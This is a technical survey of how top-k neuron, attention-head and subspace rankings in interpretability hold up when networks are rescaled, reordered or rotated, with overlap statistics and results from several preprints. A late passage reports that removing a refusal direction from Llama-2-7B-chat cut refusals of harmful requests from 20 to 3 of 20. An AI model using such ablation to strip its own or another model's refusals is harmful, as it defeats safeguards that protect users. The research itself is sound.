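Near-ties are harder to notice because the program still outputs a definite order. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most ε. A unit is certain to stay in the top-k set if its score exceeds the score in place k + 1 by more than 2ε, since its own score can fall by at most ε and the scores below the cutoff can rise by at most ε. For example, if k is 50, the scores in places 50 and 51 are 0.0103 and 0.0102, and ε is 0.0001, those two units may trade places, but every unit above 0.0104 will stay. The researcher can estimate ε by rerunning the method on the original model with a different batch size, which changes only the rounding. If the sets differ only in units within 2ε of the cutoff, the difference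 may be due to rounding alone.

### The choice of k

Agreement between two sets of top neurons can vary greatly with the cutoff. Yao and colleagues scored the MLP neurons of Pythia-1b with two variants of RelP, the linearized form of activation times gradient. One variant counted only a neuron's effects through the residual stream and attention, while the other also counted effects that pass through later MLP layers. The variants shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. These are overlap fractions of 0.84 and 0.35, or Jaccard indices of 0.72 and 0.21. Both results are far above chance. The model has 131,072 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 1,024 would share about 8 on average.

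These are two methods applied to one model, rather than one method applied to a model and its twin, so some disagreement is legitimate. A different change to the method mattered much less. The top 50 neurons were the same, in the same order, whether the gradient was multiplied by the activation or by the activation's difference from its value on a sentence with the opposite subject number. The two top-1,024 sets shared 944 neurons.

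The paper's main circuit has 18 neurons, all of which ranked in the top 35 under both of the variants that disagreed. The conclusion about the circuit therefore depended on the part of the ranking where the two variants mostly agreed. Kim recommends reporting overlap at the k that the researcher's procedure uses. A test at k = 10 gives little information about a procedure that deletes 1,000 neurons.

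One can also choose k from the model's behavior. Yao and colleagues use the smallest k for which the top-k neurons account for at least 50% of the effect, both when ablated and when given their activations from the opposite sentence. These effects are invariant, so an equivariant ranking should give the same k in a twin. The 50% threshold is still a choice, and Yao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30% and 70%. The number of neurons generally still fell during training, but at 70% it rose again at Pythia-1b's final checkpoint.

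If no single k is natural, the researcher can plot the overlap against k, along with the chance line k/n. Both equal 1 at k = n, where each set contains every unit, so a rise toward that end is not evidence of agreement. For the activation ranking in the four-unit network, the overlaps for k = 1 to 4 are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, and the chance levels are 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so the overlap never exceeds chance. In the 1,000-unit example with the swapped top tens, the overlap stays at 0 up to k = 10 and reaches 1 at k = 20. A researcher who chose k after seeing that curve could report either complete agreement or none, so she should fix k beforehand or show the whole curve. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the same curve.

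### Averaging over inputs

Most importance scores vary from one input to the next. A researcher can average each unit's score over the inputs and rank the units once, as Yao and colleagues do with 400 sentence pairs. A researcher can also rank the units separately for each input, compare the model with its twin on that input, and average the agreement over all inputs. Both procedures give full agreement, apart from ties and rounding, if the score is invariant under the reparameterization, but they can give opposite results if it isn't.

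Suppose we score two ReLU units by activation, with k = 1, and the twin multiplies unit B's activation by 1.5.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, both networks | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Unit B, original | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unit B, twin | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Unit A is first in both networks on input 1, and unit B is first in both on input 2, so the average agreement per input is 1. But the top unit by mean score changes from A to B between the networks, so averaging the scores first gives an agreement of 0. If unit A's activation on input 2 were 5 instead of 0, its mean would be 7.5 and it would stay first in both networks after averaging. But the top unit on input 2 would change from A to B, so the average agreement per input would be 1/2.

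Whether to average neuron scores across inputs before ranking them should depend on the claim. "These neurons handle subject-verb agreement" is about a whole set of sentences, so the scores need to be averaged first. "These neurons produced this answer" is about one input, and comparing averaged scores could miss a change in the ranking for that input.

A neuron's rank can also depend on whether its scores are averaged with their signs or as absolute values. If a neuron's activation times gradient is 3 on one input and −3 on another, its signed mean is 0 but its mean absolute value is 3. The signed mean suits a claim about which neurons push the output in one direction overall, and the mean absolute value suits a claim about which neurons have a large effect in either direction.

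## What can be compared after a rotation?

After a general rotation of the residual stream, each coordinate of the twin mixes many coordinates of the original. Researchers can't turn the twin's top-k list back into a list of original coordinates, so overlap scores for lists no longer apply. Researchers can still compare totals, directions and subspaces.

### Why scores for single coordinates change

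Suppose a stream has two coordinates, with activation h = (2, 0) and gradient g = (1, 0). Multiplying activation by gradient in each coordinate gives contributions of (2, 0), so the first coordinate accounts for the whole effect. If the twin rotates the stream by 45 degrees, the activation becomes (√2, √2), the gradient becomes (1/√2, 1/√2), and the contributions become (1, 1). The total is still 2, but each coordinate contributes half.

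The outer product M = hᵀg shows why. Its entry in row i and column j is hᵢgⱼ, so the contributions lie on the diagonal and their total is the trace, the sum of the diagonal. The rotation turns h into hG and g into gG, so M becomes GᵀMG. Since GGᵀ = I,

trace(GᵀMG) = trace(MGGᵀ) = trace(M)

The diagonal entries, however, can change. In the example, M has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while GᵀMG has a 1 in all four places. Averaging the scores over many inputs doesn't prevent this, because the average of M changes by the same formula.

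Each coordinate of the twin corresponds to a unit direction u in the original stream and contributes (h·u)(g·u). Over all directions, this contribution ranges from (h·g − ‖h‖‖g‖)/2 to (h·g + ‖h‖‖g‖)/2, which is 0 to 2 in the example. There is always a rotation that gives every coordinate the same contribution, h·g/d, where d is the number of coordinates in the stream. The coordinates then can't be ranked by contribution.

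Totals for groups of coordinates stay the same if the transformation mixes coordinates only within each group. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) proves this for any invertible transformation of that kind. Activations and gradients transform in opposite ways, so the changes cancel within each group. If every group has one member, the only such transformations are rescalings and sign flips.

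A direction's score also stays the same if the direction rotates with the stream. If v becomes vG, then (h·v)(g·v) has the same value in both networks. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) takes this approach, deriving a set of directions from the network and then scoring them with integrated gradients, a method chosen partly because it is consistent under changes of coordinates.

Some measures compare all the activations at once. Han compared the activations of one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with rotated copies. The squared difference grew to about 700,000 at a full random rotation. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score based on the dot products between activations on different inputs, showed no difference at any rotation. That makes CKA useful for comparing two models, but it can't test a method for finding important neurons, because a model and its rotated twin get a perfect score whichever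 neurons the method selects.

### Principal angles

To test the method, the researcher compares the subspaces it selects. If the method returns k directions, they span a k-dimensional subspace. If it returns k coordinates, she can use the span of the corresponding coordinate axes.

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. All the angles are 0° if the subspaces coincide and 90° if they are perpendicular.

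The researcher can compute them in three steps.

1. Put the twin's k directions in the rows of a matrix V, and map them back by computing VGᵀ.
2. Replace the rows of VGᵀ with k perpendicular unit vectors that have the same span, and call the result W. Do the same with the original's directions to get U.
3. Compute the k × k matrix of dot products C = UWᵀ and take its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σₖ. These are the cosines of the principal angles.

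The last step relies on a 1973 result by Björck and Golub, which *JIVEAdapter* (2026) restates with a short proof. Any unit vector in the first subspace is aU for some unit vector a, and any unit vector in the second is bW for some unit vector b. Their dot product is aUWᵀbᵀ = aCbᵀ, and its maximum is the largest singular value of C. Among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, the maximum is the next singular value.

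*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) works through an example in three dimensions. One subspace is the span of the first two axes, and the other is the span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/2, √3/2). The matrix C is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/2, so the angles are 0° and 60°.

To get a single score, researchers often average the squared cosines:

overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k

In the example, the mean squared cosine is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of C, so the score can be computed without the third step's decomposition. If each subspace is spanned by k axes and the two share m of them, C has m ones and zeros elsewhere, and the score is m/k. The mean squared cosine therefore extends the overlap fraction from lists to subspaces.

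Near 0°, the cosine hardly changes with the angle, so in single precision a rounding error of 0.00000006 in the cosine can produce a computed angle of 0.02°. A computed angle that small is consistent with perfect agreement.

### What chance would give

Take a fixed k-dimensional subspace and a random unit vector in d dimensions. The vector's squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has an average of 1/d. We can choose coordinates so that the subspace is the span of the first k axes, so the vector's projection onto the subspace has an average squared length of k/d. A random k-dimensional subspace has k such vectors as its basis. The sum of the squared cosines is therefore k × k/d on average, and their mean is

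k/d

This is the same chance level as for lists of k units out of d, so the correction for chance is also the same. When k is much smaller than d, individual results vary around this average with a standard deviation of about √2/d. For 10 dimensions out of 2,048, chance is 0.0049 with a standard deviation of 0.0007.

The chance level depends on what a paper averages. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them and compares the result with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the chance level for such subspaces would be about 0.05 with plain cosines and 0.004 with squared cosines.

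Average angles are even harder to interpret. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), random low-dimensional subspaces of a stream with about 4,000 dimensions had a mean principal angle of 88.7°. In a stream of that size, two three-dimensional subspaces at 80° to each other have a mean squared cosine of 0.03, which is 40 times chance, even though they look almost perpendicular.

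An overlap can also easily exceed k/d, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) illustrates. It extracted four-dimensional subspaces for a model's persona from four domains, including medicine and code. The mean overlap between pairs was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But subspaces for writing style had an overlap of 0.801, and those for topic had 0.455. Almost any two subspaces from a model's activations may overlap far more than random ones, so the comparison with style and topic is more informative than the factor of 657.

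One reason k/d can understate chance overlap is that activations don't fill the stream evenly. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, estimated that the activations of small GPT-2-style models effectively use as few as roughly 10 of 768 dimensions in the middle layers. Two random five-dimensional subspaces within the same ten dimensions would have a mean squared cosine of 0.5, compared with a k/d of 5/768, or about 0.0065. Oskin warns that angles near 90° are easy to overinterpret in high dimensions and compares each measurement with a matched control. For a twin, a suitable control is a subspace of the same size that a deliberately uninformative method selects from the same activations.

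### Principal components and top-k axes

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, in order of variance. A method that returns the first k of them should pass the test under any rotation. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original activations, the twin's covariance matrix is GᵀΣG. A principal component v with variance λ satisfies vΣ = λv, so

(vG)(GᵀΣG) = vΣG = λ(vG)

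The twin therefore has the principal component vG, with the same variance. Mapping back restores v, and all the principal angles are zero.

The proof requires a gap between the variances in places k and k + 1. If they are equal, the data doesn't determine which direction belongs in the subspace, and if they are nearly equal, rounding errors may change which direction is selected. Ties among the first k variances don't affect the subspace. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that directions with equal eigenvalues (here, variances) are fixed only up to a rotation among themselves, and such a rotation doesn't change their span.

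Suppose a method returns the k coordinates with the highest variance. Axis j of the twin maps back to column j of G, which is generally not an axis of the original. For example, if the original has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1, and the twin rotates them by 30°, the twin's coordinates have variances of 3.25 and 1.75. When k = 1, the method selects the first coordinate in both models, but the twin's first axis maps back to a direction 30° from the original's, so the squared cosine between them is 0.75. The twin's first principal component maps back exactly to the original's first principal component.

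The result of 0.75 is above the chance level of 1/2, although the method selected a different direction. The squared cosine averages 0.82 over all rotations of two coordinates, so the 30-degree angle isn't a special case. The average is above chance because, even when the rotation is random, the method uses the data to select the twin's axis closest to the high-variance direction.

The same thing happens in large streams. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1. In a randomly rotated twin, coordinate j has a variance of 1 + 99G₁ⱼ², so the method selects the axis with the largest entry in the first row of G. The squared cosine between that axis and the original one is typically about 0.0035. This is roughly 15 times the value expected by chance, but the two directions are still more than 86° apart. An overlap above k/d can show that a method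 responds to the data without showing that it selects the same directions in both networks.

### What the angles leave out

Principal angles depend only on the two subspaces, not on how the directions within them are ranked. If one method returns three directions in order of importance and another returns the same three in reverse, all the angles are zero. To test the order, a researcher can compare the subspaces spanned by each method's top k directions for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

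The mean squared cosine can also be the same for different kinds of disagreement, which a list of the angles would distinguish. Four angles of 0°, 0°, 0° and 90° give 0.75, as do four angles of 30°. In the first case the subspaces share three dimensions and are orthogonal in the fourth, while in the second they have no direction in common.

The score also depends on the size of the subspaces, because large subspaces must overlap. Two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space share at least 2k − d dimensions, so two 600-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have at least 432 principal angles of zero.

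If the two subspaces differ in size, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides the sum of squared cosines by the smaller dimension. A score of 1 then means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one. The score expected by chance is the larger dimension divided by d. For example, a single direction and a random subspace with half the stream's dimensions have an expected overlap of 1/2.

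### When the transformation also stretches the space

Attention heads and linear layers allow transformations that stretch some directions more than others, and principal components no longer pass the test under these transformations. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, and the twin triples the second. The variances become 4 and 9, so the first principal component switches to the second coordinate. Even after mapping back, it is at 90° to the original model's first component. Uniform scaling avoids this problem because it multiplies every variance by the same factor.

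Angles between directions also depend on the coordinates used to measure them. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, but tripling the second coordinate turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 3), which are about 72° apart. Subspaces that coincide do so in any coordinates, so perfect agreement is unaffected. For partial agreement, the researcher has to choose the coordinates in advance, and the original model's are the natural choice.

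Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect of such transformations on small image classifiers. Cain multiplied a hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final layer to compensate. On handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. The mean Jaccard index between each image's ten nearest neighbors before the change and its ten nearest after was 0.72. Cain reads this as about 28% of the neighbors changing, but an index of 0.72 corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbors out of 10, so closer to one in six changed.

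Cain suggests whitening, which transforms the activations so that their covariance matrix is the identity. If the researcher whitens both networks' activations, they differ only by a rotation, so she can use principal angles again. But every direction now has a variance of 1, so she needs something other than variance to choose among them. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the eigenvectors of a second matrix after whitening. If no two eigenvalues are equal, any invertible transformation leaves these eigenvectors unchanged, apart from reflections.

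### Sparse autoencoder features

The features of a sparse autoencoder are directions rather than coordinates, so they can survive a rotation. An autoencoder computes feature activations z from the stream h with an encoder matrix E, and reconstructs the stream with a decoder matrix D:

z = φ(hE + b), ĥ = zD + c

Here φ is a nonlinear function, and b and c are biases. To carry the autoencoder to the twin, the researcher replaces E with GᵀE, D with DG and c with cG. The feature activations are

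φ(hGGᵀE + b) = φ(hE + b) = z

and the reconstruction is zDG + cG = ĥG. Sweeney states this result for signed permutations, but the proof uses only GGᵀ = I, so it holds for every rotation. The reconstruction error is also unchanged.

This agreement follows from algebra and doesn't test the procedure that found the features. To test the procedure, the researcher has to train a new autoencoder on the twin's activations. The carried autoencoder has the same training loss on those activations as the original has on its own model's, so the new run could find the same features, but it may not. Sweeney notes that autoencoders trained from different random seeds can learn different features because of the optimization, the order of the data, or feature splitting, in which one run finds several narrow features where another finds one broad feature.

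The optimizer can make training really depend on the coordinates. Adam and its variants, which most researchers use, scale each weight's step using a running average of its squared gradient. Sweeney shows that these averages transform correctly under signed permutations but not under general rotations. Adam would therefore follow a different path on the rotated activations, even with a correspondingly rotated starting point and the same data order.

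To separate the effect of the rotation from variation between seeds, a researcher can train several autoencoders with different seeds on the original model's activations and several on the twin's. After mapping the twin's decoder directions back to the original basis, she compares agreement between the two networks with agreement among seeds within one network. Only a difference between these two levels of agreement would point to the rotation.

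Researchers have also tried to transfer autoencoders between models that aren't twins, which requires estimating the rotation from the two models' activations on the same inputs. If H₁ and H₂ hold the two models' centered activations, one row per token, and H₁ᵀH₂ has the singular value decomposition XSYᵀ, the rotation that best turns H₁ into H₂ is XYᵀ, the orthogonal Procrustes solution. For exact twins, it recovers the full rotation only if the activations span all d dimensions, which requires at least d tokens.

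*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied this to five small transformers trained with different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others' activations. Once a single rotation was fitted at each location, its explained variance was within 0.025 of its value on the original model. The rotations were large, at a distance of 9.4 to 10.7 from the identity matrix, compared with about 11.3 for a random rotation of these 64-dimensional streams.

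Sweeney found the opposite with Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version further trained on mathematics. The autoencoder's normalized error was 0.301 on its own model, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. The error rose to 0.673 when Sweeney applied the autoencoder to the other model without a rotation, and to 1.115 with a fitted rotation. Whitening before fitting the rotation raised it to 5.210, which Sweeney attributes to very unequal scales in the whitened directions. A rotation estimated between two different models is therefore a hypothesis to check on new data, whereas a twin's recorded rotation is exact.

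### How close a rotation is to a signed permutation

Some rotations barely mix the coordinates, and lists of neurons may still be roughly comparable. Theorem 2.2 in Sweeney's preprint measures how close an orthogonal matrix Q is to a signed permutation P. The sum of the squared differences between their entries is

‖Q − P‖² = 2d − 2 trace(QᵀP)

because each matrix has squared entries that add up to d. The nearest signed permutation P* is therefore the one with the largest trace(QᵀP). To find it, we choose one entry from each row and column of Q so that the sum of their absolute values is as large as possible, and give P* the same signs in those places. This is the same assignment problem that recovers an unrecorded signed permutation from correlations.

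The average absolute value of the chosen entries is the discrete-content ratio:

ρ(Q) = trace(QᵀP*) / d

It equals 1 only if Q is a signed permutation. The theorem also gives the factorization Q = RP*, where R is the rotation that remains after matching the coordinates.

For a 30-degree rotation of two coordinates, P* is the identity and ρ = cos 30° ≈ 0.87. A 60-degree rotation has the same ratio because its nearest signed permutation, which swaps the coordinates and flips one sign, is a 90-degree rotation, leaving 30 degrees of mixing. The lowest ratio for two coordinates is 0.71, at 45 degrees.

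In a large stream, a random rotation has a ratio slightly above zero because the assignment can pick out the largest entries. Sweeney computed the ratio ρ for rotations fitted between pairs of models with 1,536 coordinates. The ratio was 0.966 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the model it descends from, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The ratio with Qwen2-1.5B, from an earlier generation, was 0.110, slightly above the null level of 0.088.

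A high ratio doesn't guarantee that every coordinate has a counterpart. If a rotation mixes two of 1,000 coordinates by 45 degrees and leaves the rest unchanged, ρ is 0.9994, but a top-k list that contains just one of those two coordinates has no equivalent in the twin. Before comparing lists, the researcher should check both the average and the matched entry of Q for each coordinate on her list.

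## What have tests on trained networks found?

Researchers have tested lists of important neurons and attention heads on trained networks by rescaling or reordering the components, but not by rotating them. The main results are in three single-author preprints from 2026. Asiaee tested hidden units in image classifiers. Kim tested attention heads in text and image models, and MLP neurons in one language model. Sweeney tested MLP neurons and residual coordinates.

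Asiaee and Kim rescaled components but left them in place, so raw and mapped overlap are the same in their tests. Sweeney moved components without rescaling them, so a method unaffected by the move should have low raw overlap and perfect mapped overlap.

### Hidden units in image classifiers

Asiaee used two kinds of network. One is a small convolutional network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, with 256 units in its last hidden layer. The other is ResNet-56, a deeper network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 64 units in that layer. Asiaee ranked the units of the last hidden layer by each score and kept the top half in the network.

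Asiaee made each twin by multiplying each unit's activations by a separate random factor and dividing that unit's outgoing weights by the same factor. The factors ranged from 0.01 to 100 in one test and from 0.1 to 10 in another, with ten draws for each range. The tests used five trained copies of the small network and three of ResNet-56. The logits of a model and its twin never differed by more than 0.00001.

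The table gives the mean Jaccard index between the units kept in the original and those kept in the twin. The output-based score multiplies the variance of a unit's activation by the squared norm of its outgoing weights.

| Network | Factors | Output-based score | Variance alone | Weight magnitude | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.01 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.359 | 0.333 |
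| Small network | 0.1 to 10 | 1.000 | 0.371 | 0.378 | 0.333 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.01 to 100 | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.356 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.1 to 10 | 1.000 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.356 |

A Jaccard index of 0.346 means that the two sets of 128 units shared about 66, compared with 64 expected by chance. With the narrower range of factors, they shared about 69. The near-total loss of agreement is unsurprising with factors this large. The wider range can multiply one unit's variance by 10,000, the square of 100, and divide another's by as much. Even the narrower range can multiply or divide a variance by 100. These results show that large rescaling can change a variance ranking, but not how much a small change of scale would affect it.

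Asiaee rescaled saved activations and the final layer's weights rather than rewriting the whole network and running it again, so the logit check covers only the last step of the computation. For an ordinary ReLU unit this makes little difference, because rescaling the incoming weights would produce the same rescaled activations. In ResNet-56, residual connections add the outputs of several blocks, so a complete twin would need matching changes in all the blocks that contribute to a unit.

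Asiaee also tested whether the choice of units affected the network's behavior. After replacing the discarded units with constants, Asiaee copied the activations of about half the remaining units from a different input, in both the reduced network and the full one, and recorded how often the two networks predicted the same class. For the small network with its original scales, the predictions agreed in 67.5% of cases when units were selected by the output-based score and 66.6% when they were selected by variance, a difference within the variation between runs.

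With the widest range of factors, the gap between variance and the output-based score grew to 13.1 percentage points. The output-based score keeps the same units in the twin, so its agreement should still be about 67.5%. That would put variance at about 54%, close to the 53.8% for units chosen at random. At the scales that training produced, variance had worked about as well as the output-based score.

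Comparing accuracy after retraining could easily have missed such a difference. In a separate experiment, Asiaee pruned the last MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, with six methods, then trained each pruned model for ten more epochs. All finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original model's 84.62% accuracy. Removing units at random gave the best single result, 85.30%.

### Attention heads

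Kim ran the largest set of tests, mostly on attention heads. The main group is 66 audits of four text classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each audit covers one layer and one pair of matrices, either query and key or value and output. Kim rescaled the pair by a different factor in every head and ranked the heads by gradient norm before and after, using the same 128 examples both times. No predicted label changed in any audit.

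The median overlap between the two top-3 sets was 1/3, meaning that only one of the three highest-ranked heads stayed in the top three. Overlap in individual audits ranged from 0 to 1. Each layer in these models has 12 heads, so two random sets of three share no heads 38% of the time and exactly one 49% of the time, which also gives a median of one shared head.

Kim's three repairs (head ablation, the path-normalized score and balancing) each selected the same top three heads in the model and its twin in all 66 audits. Algebra guarantees this agreement in exact arithmetic, so the audits show only that rounding didn't change which heads were selected. With only 12 heads, the scores usually have clear gaps between them, which makes this test much easier than ranking thousands of neurons whose scores are nearly equal.

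Kim ran 324 audits on DistilBERT alone to test how the result depends on the size of the factors. The audits covered all six layers, both pairs of matrices, samples of 32, 128 and 256 examples, three random selections of examples, and three ranges of factors. The mean top-3 overlap was 0.787 with mild factors (0.72 after correction for chance) and 0.512 with strong ones (0.35 after correction). Again, no predicted label changed. The ranking therefore changes gradually as the factors grow, and mild rescaling leaves most of it intact.

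Kim repeated the layer-level audits on an image transformer and on larger language models. The table also includes the result for MLP neurons.

| Model | Component | Set size | Median overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four text classifiers | Attention heads | 3 of 12 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| ViT-base, an image transformer | Attention heads | 3 of 12 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| GPT-2-medium | Attention heads | 3 of 16 | 0.333 | 0.188 |
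| GPT-2-large | Attention heads | 3 of 20 | 0.333 | 0.150 |
| TinyLlama | MLP neurons | 128 of 5,632 | 0.352 | 0.023 |

In the GPT-2 models, a median of one shared head is better than chance, because more than half of random pairs of sets would share none. The outputs matched almost perfectly there too. In one audit of GPT-2-large, rounding changed the most likely next token about once in 2,000 predictions, and Kim reports no other such changes in the language models.

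### MLP neurons in a language model

Of Kim's experiments, the one on TinyLlama comes closest to testing a typical list of important neurons. Kim rescaled the up and down weights of the SwiGLU neurons in layers 0, 11 and 21, ranked all 5,632 neurons in each layer by gradient norm, and compared the top 128.

The median overlap of 0.352 corresponds to 45 shared neurons out of 128. This overlap is close to the result for attention heads, but random sets of this size would share only about three neurons. The gradient ranking therefore kept some information about the neurons despite the rescaling, although it replaced the other 83. A researcher who started from the twin would have published a mostly different list of important neurons for that layer.

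This evidence is limited. It comes from three audits, all on one model with 1.1 billion parameters, using gradients from eight passages of 128 tokens. The audits also test the raw norm of a neuron's weight gradients, while studies that look for the neurons behind a behavior more often use activation times gradient, which rescaling doesn't change.

### What happens when the selected heads are removed

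A difference between the two lists matters less if removing either set of components has the same effect. Kim tested this by ranking the heads in a model and its twin, removing the selected heads, and measuring accuracy on the full validation set. Some tests removed three heads from one layer. Others ranked all the model's heads together and removed the lowest or highest 15%.

| Heads removed | Median Jaccard index | Range | Largest difference in accuracy |
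|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest three in a layer | 0.20 | 0 to 1 | 1.47 points |
| Highest three in a layer | 0.20 | 0 to 1 | 10.05 points |
| Lowest 15% in the model | 0.517 | 0.333 to 0.692 | 43.92 points |
| Highest 15% in the model | 0.294 | 0.158 to 0.467 | 27.18 points |

The difference of 43.92 points comes from an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. Kim removed the 22 of its 144 attention heads with the lowest gradient scores. Accuracy fell to 50.92%, close to guessing, when the scores came from the original model, but only to 94.84% when they came from the twin. Rescaling happened to produce a much better list of heads to remove.

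These two lists differed in only four heads, and no other pair in the 14 whole-model pruning tests agreed more closely. Yet those four heads made the difference between a working classifier and a useless one, so a high overlap doesn't guarantee that two lists are interchangeable. In single layers, by contrast, pairs of low-ranked sets with little in common had nearly the same effect on accuracy. Removing any three unimportant heads from one layer probably does little harm.

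Milder factors also changed the outcome on some tasks. Kim rescaled the value and output matrices of RoBERTa models and removed the lowest 15% of heads. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences have the same meaning, the lists had a Jaccard index of 0.630 and the accuracies differed by 17.89 points. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, removing the highest 15% gave an index of 0.419 and a difference of 18.47 points. On film reviews, the lists also changed, but the accuracies were within one point of each other.

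Recomputing the scores during pruning didn't solve the problem. When Kim removed RoBERTa's highest-ranked heads in several rounds and recomputed the gradients each round, the final lists for MRPC had a Jaccard index of only 0.244 and the accuracies differed by 13.48 points.

Balancing the matrices beforehand made the lists identical in all 14 whole-model tests and eliminated the difference in accuracy. Kim notes that the shared list could still be a bad one, because removing the same essential heads from two networks gives perfect agreement and equally poor performance.

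### Reordered neurons and residual coordinates

Sweeney applied the test to four published methods for picking out neurons or coordinates. One, published by Dai and colleagues in 2022, finds "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that a model supposedly relies on to recall a particular fact. Sweeney tested it on BERT, whose MLP layers use GELU, so he could reorder the neurons but not rescale them. The other three methods pick out coordinates of the residual stream in models with RMSNorm. For these, Sweeney reordered the coordinates and randomly flipped their signs.

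In one example, the method looks for a direction in Llama-2-7B-chat that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Another example concerns a direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in TinyLlama. A direction involves every coordinate of the residual stream, but researchers sometimes summarize it by listing the coordinates with the largest values. In the remaining example, the method ranks residual coordinates by activation times gradient in four language models.

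| List | Component | Error in the check | Shared before mapping | After mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons, BERT | MLP neurons | 0.000032 | None | Same neurons |
| Refusal direction, Llama-2-7B-chat | Residual coordinates | 0.000034 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sycophancy direction, TinyLlama | Residual coordinates | 0.000029 | 0 of 10 on average | Same steering effect |
| Activation times gradient, four models | Residual coordinates | 0.000021 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

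The error column measures different things in different rows. For BERT it is the error in the MLP layer, and for the refusal direction and the activation-times-gradient lists it is the error in the logits. For sycophancy it is the average error in the steering effect, which is how far adding the direction to the stream shifts the model's preference between two kinds of continuation.

Sweeney reports raw overlaps from 0 of 2 to 0 of 10 for the whole group. The lists of residual coordinates have ten entries, so the list of knowledge neurons probably had two. That is a very small sample, and the same test on a list of 50 or 500 neurons would be useful.

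These raw overlaps are about what chance would give. Two random sets of ten coordinates from Llama-2's 4,096 share 0.02 on average. TinyLlama has 2,048 coordinates and 22 layers, so chance would give about one shared coordinate across all layers. For a sentiment direction in that model, Sweeney found an average of 0.05 shared coordinates per layer, or one in total. The sets for the sycophancy direction and a separate refusal direction shared none.

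The perfect agreement after mapping is also unsurprising. If a transformation only reorders neurons, their scores are reordered in the same way, whether the method uses ablation, raw gradients or mean activation. Even the scores that failed under rescaling would pass this test. Sweeney's results therefore show that a published coordinate number is meaningless without its coordinate system, but not that knowledge neurons or refusal coordinates are better supported than other lists.

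The sign flips don't affect these lists of residual coordinates, because the lists use absolute sizes or activation times gradient, which don't depend on the signs. A method that selects the coordinates with the highest positive activations would pick different ones in the twin, because a large positive value can become a large negative one.

For the refusal direction, Sweeney first reproduced the original result by running the published code. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing it reduced refusals from 20 to 3 out of 20 harmful requests. At the layer and token position the original researchers used, Sweeney's direction had a cosine of 0.984 with theirs. However, the automatic selection step selected layer 12 in Sweeney's run, while the released direction comes from layer 14. Repeating a method on the same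 model can therefore change the method's result more than an exact rewriting of the model does.

### Twins that go on training

A twin stops computing the same function as the original once either one is trained further. To study what happens to the map between their coordinates after that, Sweeney made nine relabeled copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained them on ordinary text, code or mathematics. Sweeney then tried to match the residual coordinates of 18 pairs of copies from their activations, and checked the matches against the relabeling recorded at the start.

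After 1,500 training steps, directly matching the final models recovered 60.3% of the coordinates on average. Matching checkpoints saved every two steps and combining the resulting maps recovered 91.1%. The second approach was less reliable on Llama-3.2-1B, recovering 66.9% compared with 70.3% for direct matching. In the worst run, two faulty matches displaced nearly all of the 2,048 coordinates, and the error carried over into every later map.

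Direct matching sometimes fails because it uses too little text. For one pair of Qwen models after 200 steps, Sweeney recovered 41% of the coordinates with 270 tokens and 99% with 7,873. Exact twins need far less text. If a researcher compares two lists through a map that is only 60% correct, even a perfectly consistent method will appear inconsistent. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the original record of the map.

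Ordinary fine-tuning leaves most coordinates in the same position. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B to those of a version further trained on mathematics, 96.2% had the same position in both. For several chat models and their base models, the figure was 100%. It is therefore reasonable to compare neurons directly by position in such pairs, although the two models compute different functions and the important neurons may really have changed.

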